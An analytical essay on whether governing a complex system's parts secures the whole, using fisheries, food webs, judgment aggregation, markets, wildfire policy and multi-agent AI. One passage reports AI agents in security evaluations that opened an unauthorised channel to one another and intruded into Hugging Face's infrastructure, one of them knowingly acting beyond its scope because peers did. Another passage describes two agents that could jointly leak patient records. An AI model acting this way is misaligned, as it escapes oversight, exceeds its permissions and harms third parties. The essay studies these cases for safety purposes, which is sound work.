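# Can a complex system be controlled by governing its parts? Evidence from ecosystems, economies and groups of AI agents

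## What does it mean to govern the parts rather than the whole?

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, roughly defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in ways that make the whole more than a simple sum. Fisheries, banking systems and markets fit this definition, as do groups of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to plan and take actions over many steps. Governing such a system means influencing, directing or controlling its behaviour, according to *Governance mechanisms and approaches for complex systems definitions*, a glossary from Engineering X, a British engineering-safety programme. Regulators mostly do this by writing rules for the parts, since an inspector can visit a bank or board a boat. But the results they want are usually properties of the whole system, such as a fishery that still has fish in ten years or a banking system that does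 not collapse. People have long asked whether rules for the parts can produce those results, and the arrival of AI agents has made the question pressing.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats that set out before dawn. A voice on the radio tells them to turn back because someone has sighted whales. Ninety boats do so, some because their captains cannot bear to hurt the animals and others because their captains fear a fine. The other ten carry on and are home with a catch by afternoon, while the ninety sit at the quay with empty holds. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

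A *part*, or component, is one unit of a system that somebody can inspect or regulate alone. Here it is a boat with its captain. The *interactions* are whatever passes between the parts, such as the radio warning, the competition for the same fish, and the sight of a rival's full hold. An *institution* is a lasting set of roles, rules, monitoring and sanctions within which the parts act, such as a harbourmaster with the power to fine. Political scientists often define institutions more broadly. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) includes norms and shared strategies that nobody wrote down. A *system-level property* is something true of the fleet but not of any single boat, such as whether restraint lasts the season. An examiner who tested every captain on the first morning would pass ninety of them, but that result would be a poor predictor of their behaviour on the tenth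 morning, because by then they have seen who got paid.

Rules on the parts can fail even when every part obeys them. In the harbour story, ten of the boats misbehaved, so someone who favours such rules could answer that the regulator need only catch those ten. But suppose the law lets each boat land five tonnes a day, and the stock can replace 400 tonnes a day. If a hundred boats each land their limit, they take 500 tonnes a day, and the stock shrinks although nobody has broken a rule. Bariach and Law say that no real environment will contain only well-behaved agents, which their harbour illustrates, and also that a collection of well-behaved agents need not make a well-behaved collective, as with the five-tonne fleet. The second problem is harder for a regulator who trusts inspection, because inspectors would find no violations.

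### Emergence, in the modest sense

The usual word for this is emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes an ambitious version from a modest one. In the ambitious version, wholes have fundamentally new causal powers that their physical parts lack. In the modest version, the physical parts and their arrangement determine everything, but the whole still has regular behaviour that people can study at that level. Only the modest version matters for regulation. Simon also held the modest version, writing that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts in the "pragmatic sense" that its properties are hard to work out, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction.

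In the classic statement of the problem, *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. The nitrogen tunnels through to the other side about thirty billion times a second, turning the molecule inside out, so over time the molecule favours neither orientation, which matches the symmetry of the laws. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, is too big to flip. Every sugar molecule that a living organism makes twists the same way and stays that way, even though the underlying laws are still symmetric. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before anyone explained it.

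A regulator who inspects parts one at a time is worse off than those physicists, who at least knew how their particles interact. A sceptical notebook entry, also titled *Emergent Properties*, finds it unremarkable that wholes have properties that do not follow from those of their separate parts. The pressure of a gas is emergent in this sense. It would be a much stronger claim that some properties do not follow even from the parts and their relations. The weaker claim is enough to justify worrying about the fishing fleet, because the inspector has a file on every boat but no record of how many boats there are.

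Anderson's essay gives less support to pessimism about regulation than its title might suggest. Anderson doubted that physics offers much of a parallel to complex cultural and biological systems, except that building a whole up from its parts is nearly hopeless, while taking it apart afterwards can be very fruitful. Regulators can often take a system apart in this sense, by watching it fail and tracing the failure back. A system can also be hard to predict but easy to steer. Nobody can forecast the path of one air molecule across a room, but a cheap thermostat can keep the room at twenty degrees.

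### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that governing the parts does not work can mean three different things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The **strong claim** is that no set of rules on the parts can secure the system-level property. Because this covers every possible set of rules, establishing it takes a proof, or at least an argument that covers all rules of some kind, and a history of failed rules does little to help. A single set of rules that works refutes the claim for the system in question. The claim is false for the invented fleet, because cutting the limit from five tonnes to four brings the hundred boats' total catch down to the 400 tonnes that the stock can replace.

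The **weak claim** is that a whole is not guaranteed to be sound just because each part passes its own test. One clear case is enough to establish this. Some such cases have been proved mathematically, and others are invented examples of fishing fleets. A demonstration that passing a particular test adds up to a particular property of the whole would count against the claim for that test and property. The philosopher William Wimsatt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, listed the conditions for adding up, including that the property must stay the same when the parts are swapped, regrouped or reordered. A fleet's total catch meets these conditions, so a regulator can divide a safe total into shares, and the total will stay safe if every boat keeps to its share. The captains' willingness to heed the next warning doesn't meet them, and neither does the verdict of a committee of AI models.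 Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that approval rates for the same loan applications moved by 14 percentage points or more when the same four agents spoke in a different order.

Clean cases are hard to find because someone has to set the test for the parts beforehand. With AI systems the test is usually *alignment*, the degree to which a system behaves as its developer's published standards or its users' legitimate aims require. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from bad results. If every harm counts as proof that some agent was misaligned, then by definition aligned agents can never do harm together, and the weak claim becomes untestable. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", but concedes that none of the group experiments in the paper's survey establishes that the agents were perfectly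 aligned at the start.

The same difficulty applies to an incident of July 2026. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, which should have been working in isolation, found an unauthorised channel to one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Törnberg takes this to show how much depends on the institutions around the agents. But Großmann quotes one agent that noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then carried on, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". An agent that knows an act is out of bounds and commits it anyway is itself unsound, even though its peers plainly mattered too. The incident is therefore good evidence that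 interaction can make things worse, but it does little to support the weak claim, which requires the parts to have been sound.

The **comparative claim** is that changing the interactions or the institutions does more than constraining the parts further, for the same effort. This claim probably matters most to anyone with a budget, and it is the hardest to test, because a fair trial needs both kinds of change and a common measure of effort. Törnberg proposes about half of such a trial. Researchers would take matched populations of AI research agents, put some under publishing rules from human science and others under rules written for machines, and compare the scientific records that result. Because the agents are matched, any systematic difference would come from the rules. Testing the comparative claim would also require keeping the rules fixed, spending the same amount of money on better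 agents, and comparing the two gains.

What evidence there is points both ways. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a simulation study of AI marketplaces, reports two earlier results that sit awkwardly together:

- Fu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents reputations and let them cut their links with defectors. In public goods games, where the group does best if everyone contributes and each player does better by holding back, cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85.
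- Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that under incomplete contracts, which leave some contingencies uncovered, no mechanism can eliminate the gap between what self-interested agents settle into and what would be best for the group. Agents that also give weight to the group's welfare can close it.

Fu's result favours working on the interactions, although the reputations make it a mixed case. Huang's result directly challenges any general claim that working on the interactions is more effective than changing the parts, especially since the change to the parts was only a standing instruction to each agent to maximise group welfare. Neither result measures the two kinds of effort on a common scale.

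### The addressee of a rule and its basis

The four-tonne limit is a rule on the parts, and it works, but a regulator cannot set it by inspecting individual boats. The regulator has to know how much fish the stock can replace and how many boats are fishing. If another 25 boats join the fleet, the limit has to fall to 3.2 tonnes, although nothing about the first hundred boats has changed.

Every rule has an *addressee*, who must comply with it, and a *basis*, the facts the regulator uses to set it. Those facts may concern one part or the whole system. The addressee is always a part, or a person or firm responsible for one, because a rule cannot be addressed to a sea or a market. Disputes about whether to govern the parts or the whole are therefore often about the basis. The strong claim also depends on which bases are allowed. If rules on the parts may use any facts, the claim is false wherever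 a regulator can measure the whole system and turn the measurement into enforceable limits. The claim becomes plausible if each rule may use only facts about the part it governs.

Fisheries managers have made this switch with Atlantic menhaden, a forage fish eaten by striped bass, bluefish, marine mammals and sea birds. A catch limit set on a single-stock basis depends on how much fishing the menhaden themselves can bear. In 2020 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the US east-coast states manage shared fish stocks, adopted "ecological reference points" that come from a model of menhaden and their predators. According to ASMFC's (2025) overview of its assessments, this was the first time managers on that coast had applied quantitative reference points of this sort to a forage fish. The goal is to allow as much menhaden fishing as possible while leaving enough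 food for striped bass, as ASMFC (2025) explained in announcing its latest limits. The commission chose striped bass because they were the predator most sensitive to the menhaden harvest in the model, so a limit that leaves enough food for them would probably protect the others. The limit still doesn't reflect the state of the whole sea, and it applies to the same menhaden fishers as before.

Managers can have a system-level target, however, and still set a catch limit that misses it. In 2025 a new assessment put menhaden biomass 37 percent lower than earlier models had, largely because scientists had revised their estimates of natural deaths. Before the vote on a new limit, Saving Seafood (2025), an industry news site, reported that the updated benchmarks and projections had led to a proposed coastwide limit of 108,450 tonnes, compared with the 233,550 then in force. The commission's menhaden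 board chose 186,840 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 20 percent. ASMFC said its projections showed no chance of overfishing at that limit. According to The Fisherman's *ASMFC Cuts Allowable Bunker Catch 20%*, the commission also acknowledged a 100 percent probability that fishing would kill menhaden at a rate above the ecological target.

Rules for AI agents can differ in the same way. A company could set the same kind of cap on an agent's purchases per minute in two ways. It might fix the cap at the rate that agent handled safely in testing, or it might raise and lower the cap with the state of the market in which all the agents trade.

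### Who says this about AI, and how strongly

Bajaj and colleagues use the boldest wording, writing that interaction topology, meaning who sees whose output and in what order, determines safety, and that model weights do not. They come close to the strong claim when they predict that failures will continue however much alignment improves, as long as designers leave topology to chance. But the parts evidently mattered in one of their own experiments. When four small models voted and another small model judged, the committee approved about 98 percent of applicants, whether their credit was good or bad. With a much larger model in the same arrangement, approvals rose with credit quality, from 75 to 90 percent. The researchers also report that no arrangement they tried was safe throughout, and that better voting rules and judges tend to replace one failure with another, which makes it hard to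 rest the comparative claim on their work.

Most others stay closer to the weak claim. *Institutional AI* (2026) states it almost word for word, saying that agents that satisfy alignment criteria in isolation can still drift into collusion or conflict when they interact. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) goes further, calling alignment "fundamentally a problem of collective behavior" once AI systems interact as societies. Törnberg writes that aligning individual models "will not suffice", and proposes experiments on the grounds that nobody can assume principles from human institutions will work on AI agents. Großmann still considers alignment an important but incomplete form of risk control. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli writes that the question of whether a single model behaves well "still matters" but is "the wrong size". One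 reason Baronchelli gives is an experiment in which a population of AI agents came to prefer one name for a thing, though no agent showed that preference alone.

Although their harbour example is bleak, Bariach and Law call training safe agents "essential" and expect an environment with safer agents to be safer overall. They ask for as serious an investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. This view of how to divide the effort is milder than the comparative claim because it ranks neither kind of work above the other.

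## Can parts that each pass inspection make a system that fails?

The fishing fleet that depletes its stock while every boat keeps to five tonnes is an invented example with easy arithmetic. Researchers have proved similar theorems about food webs, courts, markets and groups of AI agents. Each theorem shows that parts can pass a test individually and still form a system that fails. The theorems differ considerably in their assumptions and in how surprising they are.

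### A food web of stable species

Until the early 1970s, ecologists generally expected an ecosystem with many species and many links to be more stable than a simple one. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May proved the opposite for a large class of models. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) restated and extended his theorem.

Suppose that S species live together at an equilibrium, so that every population is holding steady. Each species also regulates itself. If it lived alone and something disturbed its numbers, they would return to balance, at a rate that May set to 1 for every species. This is the test of the parts, and every species passes. May then switched on the links. Any species affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. The strength of each effect is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical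 size of s (strictly, its standard deviation). When S is large, the community almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left-hand side is above 1.

If s = 0.2 and C = 0.25, a typical link is a fifth as strong as a species' regulation of its own numbers, and each species responds to about a quarter of the others. With 50 species, the left-hand side is 0.71 and the community is stable. It reaches 1 at 100 species and 1.41 at 200, where the community is unstable. Yet each of those 200 species would pass if an ecologist tested it in its own tank.

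The community fails because a drop in one species changes others, and those changes in turn affect the first. The eigenvalues of the table of effects are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance, with certain species up and others down, grow or fade. They are complex numbers, and a pattern grows if the real part of its eigenvalue is above zero. In May's model, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1, because each species alone would return at rate 1. The disc's radius is s√(SC), so adding species widens it. Once the radius passes 1, the disc extends past zero and some pattern of disturbance grows.

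In nature, links are not random in this way. A lynx gains from the hare and the hare loses from the lynx. Allesina and Tang worked out how the threshold moves when the two effects in each pair go together in a recognisable way. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, their formulas give these thresholds for s = 0.2 and C = 0.25:

| Links between species | Species at the threshold |
|---|---|
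| Predator and prey | about 757 |
| Random | 100 |
| Half competition, half mutual benefit | about 37 |
| Mutual benefit only | about 26 |

Predation counteracts changes in population, because more hares feed more lynxes, which then eat more hares. Competition amplifies changes, because when one competitor declines, the other gains and pushes it down further. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of the theory, gives a stability condition for the first three rows, s√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, where d is the strength of self-regulation, which May set to 1, and ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair. This correlation is about −0.64 for predators and prey, zero for random links and +0.64 for the half-and-half mixture.

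Allesina and Tang also noticed that one of these three kinds of web can be turned into another by shuffling the same interaction strengths among the same species. Only the pairing changes, yet the threshold moves from 37 species to 757. May gave a smaller example, based on earlier computer runs by Gardner and Ashby. Communities of 12 species with 15 percent of the possible links were almost never stable, but when May arranged the species in three separate groups of four, with the links inside the groups, 35 percent of the communities were stable. Both examples are good evidence that interactions matter. They don't settle the comparative claim, because nobody has said how hard it would be to rearrange a food web or to make each species regulate itself more strongly.

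The theorem applies only to small disturbances near an equilibrium, and Allesina and Tang acknowledge that ecologists believe natural systems operate far from any steady state. A community that is unstable in this sense will move away from its present balance and may lose species, but it need not collapse. The formula is also only approximate for communities of moderate size. In one set of simulations with random links, the formula gave a threshold of 160 species, but communities of up to 168 still had at least an even chance of being stable.

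Rainforests and coral reefs persist even though May's theorem predicts that such complex communities should tend to be unstable. More realistic structure alone does not explain why. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey as in a standard model of real food webs, the largest community with an even chance of stability fell from 314 species to 149. Jacquet (2016) compared May's prediction with real ecosystems and found no relationship between complexity and stability. May's theorem therefore seems a poor guide to what any particular forest will do, but it is much better evidence that tests on single species cannot show whether the whole community is stable.

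### A court that contradicts itself

The parts can also be people who reason well. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) borrows a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

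| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, the court finds by majority vote that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This kind of inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. The defendant is not liable if the court counts only the votes on liability, but has to pay if the court counts the votes on the contract and the breach and draws its conclusion from those.

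List and Pettit describe an even starker case, in which three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions fails, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though any given condition is accepted by two of them.

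It would be natural to blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that the problem is more general. They considered any procedure that turns individual judgments into group judgments, and asked it to meet three requirements:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure accepts any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which view.
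- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on people's judgments of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two separate propositions, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction. No procedure that meets all three requirements can guarantee group judgments that are complete (for each proposition, the group accepts it or its denial), consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

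The proof for three judges is short. In the table, two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Each of these propositions has two votes, so under anonymity and systematicity the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has rejected "p and q are not both true", so by completeness it must accept "p and q". But then it must also accept p, which it has rejected. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also rules out a unanimity rule. It applies equally to a panel of AI models that vote on linked questions.

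Groups can reach coherent verdicts if they give something up. A court that votes on the premises and derives the conclusion gives up systematicity, which requires deciding every proposition by the same rule, and a committee that defers to its chair gives up anonymity, which requires giving every member equal weight. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the paradox also disappears if people can be lined up in a row so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the group adopts that person's views, which are consistent. The three judges cannot form such a row, because each is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end, and a row has only two ends.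 An examiner could not discover this by interviewing one judge, because it depends on how the judges' views relate to each other.

The theorem doesn't show how often the paradox occurs, and an inconsistent group may still be well informed. In an interview, *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List recalls that the political scientist Nicholas Miller invented an "aggregate student" who gave the most common answer to every question in a multiple-choice exam. This imaginary student scored much higher than the real students' average. A whole can therefore be better than its parts in one respect, such as accuracy on each question, and worse in another, such as consistency across questions.

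### Rational shoppers and an unruly market

Economists usually test an individual for rationality. A rational consumer has a stable ranking of bundles of goods and buys the best one the budget allows. This test is quite demanding. According to Chiappori and Ekeland's *Individual Excess Demands*, three properties fully characterise smooth individual demand. Homogeneity means that doubling all prices and the budget does not change what the consumer buys. Walras's law means that the consumer spends the whole budget. The Slutsky conditions limit how purchases can respond to a price change, after adjusting for its effect on the consumer's purchasing power.

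A market of rational consumers can be less orderly than its members, as Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is what people want to have at given prices minus what they already own. *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) contains a current statement of Debreu's version. Suppose a continuous function assigns an excess demand for each of L goods to every set of relative prices, and satisfies Walras's law. As long as no price gets too close to zero, there are L rational consumers whose combined excess demand is exactly that function. The market inherits only continuity, homogeneity and Walras's law from its members. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) describes the resulting consensus among economists as "anything goes".

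Even when two traders are rational and have the same tastes, there may be nothing to determine the price they trade at or who ends up with more. Suppose one trader owns ten left gloves, another owns ten right gloves, and both care only about complete pairs. If the gloves trade one for one, each trader ends up with five pairs. If a left glove is worth four right ones, the first trader sells two left gloves for eight right ones and ends up with eight pairs, leaving two for the other trader. Supply equals demand in both cases, and would at any other price too. When left gloves become more expensive, the other trader buys fewer of them, but their owner is richer and keeps exactly that many more.

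The result changes if each trader starts with £100 instead of gloves and buys from a shop. The traders buy 20 pairs between them when every glove costs £5, but only 10 when left gloves rise to £15. Demand now falls as the price rises, because the price no longer affects how much money the traders have.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev study the general version of this remedy, which combines fixed incomes with *homothetic* tastes, meaning that someone with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Under these two conditions the whole market behaves like one rational consumer, a result they trace to Eisenberg in 1961. This imaginary consumer's tastes are a kind of average of everyone's tastes, weighted by income. If a person with £100 always spends 30 percent of it on food, and a person with £300 always spends 60 percent, the two together act like one consumer who always spends 52.5 percent.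 Neither condition is enough alone. The glove traders have homothetic tastes, yet their market does not behave like one rational consumer, and Jerison proved in 1984 that when incomes are fixed, such a consumer exists only if tastes are homothetic.

Hildenbrand (1983), in *On the "Law of Demand"*, showed another way that market demand can be orderly. It moves in the opposite direction to prices, as textbooks say it should, if everyone with the same amount to spend behaves alike and chooses consistently, and if there are fewer people at each higher level of spending. The assumption about spending levels describes the population, so interviewing a single shopper could not confirm it.

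The theorem also has technical limits. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) points out that it does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices, including those near zero. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) shows that rationality does restrict what an analyst can observe once the data include more than average demand, such as how much purchases vary between people. The theorem also proves only existence. For any badly behaved market, some set of rational consumers would produce it, but the theorem does not show that actual consumers do. It still undermines the inference from "every consumer is rational" to "the market is orderly", which is all the weak claim needs.

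### Two agents and a forbidden ability

Cosimo Spera of the software company Minerva CQ has proved that AI agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure its agents cannot leak patient records. One agent can read the records but cannot send anything out of the building, and another can send email but cannot open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, so each would pass a test for leaks. But if they can exchange data, they can leak the records together.

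Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces this situation to three abilities and one rule, which lets an agent with both of the first two abilities acquire the third, which is forbidden. More generally, a set of abilities is safe if applying the available rules to it, any number of times, never produces a forbidden ability. Spera proves that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. This can happen only if some rule requires more than one ability. If every rule required just one, any forbidden ability reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of the original sets, and testing the agents separately would be enough.

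Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians and computer scientists already knew of the same failure in other formal systems, and security researchers have spent decades studying how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera's claimed contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents that use tools. The paper also offers some evidence that the structure is common. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6 percent included at least one step that needed several abilities at once. An automatic rule identified many of these steps, and one team processed both collections, so the figure could be off. More importantly, nearly any useful work has steps like this. Booking a flight, for example, might need both a price and a visa check. The figure therefore estimates how often abilities combine, but it does not measure how often the combination is dangerous.

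A computer can easily check whether a particular group of agents is safe. It lists all the abilities the agents have between them, applies every rule whose required abilities are on the list, and adds the abilities that result. It repeats this until nothing new appears. If the final list contains no forbidden ability, the group is safe. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook. In the hospital, the check would find the leak at once, as long as someone ran it on the two agents together.

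Writing the rulebook is likely to be much harder. Somebody has to list the abilities, the ways they combine and the outcomes to forbid, and if a rule is missing, the check could miss a dangerous combination. The check may also be too strict, because it assumes that the agents pool everything. It would fail the hospital's two agents even if they had no channel between them and so could not leak anything.

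### Why the strong claim does not follow

These theorems all support the weak claim, but none comes close to proving the strong one. Spera nevertheless writes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design", which is very nearly the strong claim.

Spera's own framework contains a counterexample. Another theorem in the same paper states that every subset of a safe set is safe. A regulator could therefore list abilities that would be safe even if one agent had all of them, and forbid agents from having any others. However many agents then worked together, their combined abilities would all be on the list, and so would be safe. An inspector could enforce this rule by examining the agents one at a time. The rule might exclude useful abilities, since a hospital that lets any agent read records would have to do without agents that send email.

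Rules on the parts can also fix the other systems, at least in theory. In May's model, raising each species' self-regulation from 1 to 1.5 makes the 200-species community stable, because 1.5 exceeds s√(SC), which is 1.41. The court's contradiction disappears if the parties agree that there was a valid contract and every judge has to accept this. Each judge who finds a breach must then also find the defendant liable, so the two majorities cannot contradict each other. In the market, demand for every good would fall as its price rose if each consumer had to spend a fixed share of a fixed budget on each good. The strong claim covers this rule even though no government would impose it.

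The strong claim is easier to defend in a narrower version, where each rule may use only facts about the part it governs. The self-regulation figure of 1.5 depends on the number of species and how strongly they interact, which nobody could learn by studying one species in a tank. At 400 species it would have to rise above 2. If the typical strength of the links and the connectance stay the same, any fixed level of self-regulation will fail once a random community is large enough. Similarly, the catch limit had to fall when more boats joined the fleet, and a regulator who lists safe abilities has to know how they combine. But the rule for shoppers uses no facts about the market, so even the narrower version is not true of every system. Other theorems give general conditions under which sound parts guarantee a sound whole.

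## What happened when ecosystems were managed one species at a time?

Theorems about food webs show that stable species can form an unstable community, but not how often real managers run into trouble. People have tried for more than a century to control ecosystems one species at a time, or one process at a time, as with fire, and the results provide practical evidence. Some of these attempts did great damage elsewhere in the ecosystem, while others worked quite well. Ecologists still disagree about what caused some of the most famous failures.

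In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), the ecologists Holling and Meffe made the general case against this kind of management. They use "command and control" to mean identifying a problem and suppressing it directly, usually by holding one quantity steady. They argue that this approach assumes the problem is simple and well defined, and that doubling the effort roughly doubles the result. These assumptions rarely hold in ecosystems.

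According to Holling and Meffe, the damage starts when control succeeds, because removing natural variation, such as small fires or minor pest outbreaks, makes the system less resilient. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) defines resilience as how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. This differs from May's stability condition, which concerns whether a community returns to its balance after a small disturbance. A marble in a wide soup bowl takes longer to settle after a nudge than one in a thimble, but it is much harder to knock out.

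Apparent success also leads agencies to cut research and monitoring and focus on making the same control cheaper. People invest on the assumption that control will continue, so they demand more of it when it starts to fail. Holling and Meffe conclude that more regulation cannot solve this problem, and that managers should instead preserve the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

Their first conclusion comes close to the strong claim, but an agency could write their advice into a regulation, for example by requiring rangers to let certain fires burn. Their argument therefore counts mainly against rules that hold one quantity constant.

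### Putting out every fire

US wildfire policy is the usual example. A 1935 rule required agencies to put out each new fire by 10 a.m. the next day. Small fires had been clearing away dead wood and young growth, so as firefighters got better at putting them out, fuel built up and the fires that escaped became harder to stop. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a second effect that does not depend on fuel. Firefighters can put out most mild fires but few intense ones, so the fires that remain are disproportionately intense. In simulations that varied only how hard crews fought the fires, the share of each fire that burned severely was more than twice as high with maximum suppression as with none. Maximum suppression raised average severity as much as 102 years of a drying climate did. It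 also left the largest 1 percent of fires accounting for 91 percent of the area burned, compared with 4 percent when nobody fought them.

Suppression did reduce the amount of fire. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada where scars in tree rings record past fires. At the rate before 1880, these sites would have burned 4,346 times between 1984 and 2022, but they burned 989 times. Yet in many western forests, severe fire now makes up a larger share of the area that burns.

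A dissenting paper, *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?*, reports that severe fire has become rarer in the sequoia groves. At the rate since 1910, severe fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to that of all the groves, compared with 232 to 473 years before suppression. The two findings are compatible, because severe fire can become rarer and still make up a larger share of what burns. By the paper's figures, about a fifth of the grove area that fire reached after 1910 burned severely. Two of the earlier studies it cites put the share before suppression at 5 and 8 percent per fire.

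Kreider and colleagues also simulated a different rule, under which crews let gentle fires spread and fought the fiercer ones. The share that burned severely was about 16 percent lower than with no firefighting. In the simulation, a better rule for individual fires therefore improved the overall pattern of burning, but the researchers accept that crews could not always follow it safely, especially near houses.

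The US government has recently moved in the opposite direction. In June, *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) reported that the new US Wildland Fire Service would use "full suppression" on every wildfire it manages. The agencies that supplied its firefighters were already putting out 98 percent of their fires. The new policy may still allow some fires to burn. The service's chief said in August that firefighters, rather than land agencies, will decide when to let that happen (Richards, 2026, *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*).

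### How the same forest can settle in two different states

Foresters have had a similar problem with insects as with fire. Holling (1981), in *Forest insects, forest fires, and resilience*, compared fire control with efforts to protect balsam fir from the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the tree's needles. Both succeeded in the short term but left forests vulnerable to larger and costlier outbreaks than before.

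A model of the budworm by Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, helps to explain why. In simplified form, the population holds steady when the rate at which each budworm adds to it equals the rate at which birds remove each budworm:

R(1 − x/Q) = x/(1 + x²)

x is the density of budworms on the foliage, scaled so that the birds eat at half their maximum rate when x is 1. Q is the density at which the budworms would stop increasing even without birds, and R rises as the trees grow, because the birds have more foliage to search. An individual budworm is in most danger at intermediate densities, because birds mostly ignore budworms when they are rare and are already full when budworms are very common.

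If Q is 10 and R is 0.5, the two sides are equal at densities of about 0.7, exactly 2 and about 7.3. The middle one is a tipping point. A population just below 2 shrinks to 0.7, where the birds keep it in check, while a population just above 2 grows to 7.3, which is an outbreak. The densities of 0.7 and 7.3 are *alternative stable states*, conditions in which the same system can settle. The budworms, birds and trees follow the same rules in both, so someone who knew all the rules would still need to know the forest's history to say which state it was in.

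As the trees mature and R passes 0.56, the low state disappears and an outbreak begins. Lowering R to 0.5 does not end the outbreak, because the outbreak state is stable there too. R has to fall below about 0.38. A system shows *hysteresis* when, as here, undoing a cause does not undo its effect. In an unmanaged forest, the outbreak eventually kills enough trees to bring R down. Insecticide keeps the trees alive, which keeps R high, so another outbreak can begin as soon as the spraying lapses.

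### Fishing every species at its own maximum

Fisheries provide a broader test, because governments have regulated many fish stocks individually for decades. The most common target is *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest average catch that a fleet can keep taking under existing conditions. An unfished stock is usually close to the limit of what its habitat can support, so it produces little surplus. Fishing thins the stock, which leaves more food for the survivors and speeds up growth. But if the fleet takes too many fish, too few remain to produce much surplus.

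In the simplest model, a fish stock of B tonnes adds rB(1 − B/K) tonnes a year, where K is its unfished size and r is its maximum growth rate. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the stock adds 36 tonnes a year at 900 tonnes, 100 at 500 tonnes, and 36 again at 100 tonnes. The maximum sustainable yield is therefore 100 tonnes a year, which the fleet can get by keeping the stock at 500 tonnes and catching a fifth of it every year.

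This calculation treats r and K as fixed, although both depend on how many predators the species has and how much food it has. BCcampus' *Tutorial* (2023), a student exercise, shows how much this can matter in an invented ecosystem called Anchovy Bay. Students calculate the maximum yield of each species twice, first keeping its predators and prey at constant numbers, as a single-species assessment in effect does, and then letting the whole food web respond.

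| Species | Maximum yield, other species constant | Maximum yield, food web responds |
|---|---|---|
| Cod | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Whiting | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Mackerel | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Anchovy | 1.56 | at least 3.15 |
| Shrimp | 2.46 | 0.62 |

The single-species estimate is nearly right for cod. For shrimp it is four times too high, because it leaves out competition between the fishery and the shrimp's predators. For anchovy it is too low by at least half. A manager could not correct all these estimates by raising them all or lowering them all.

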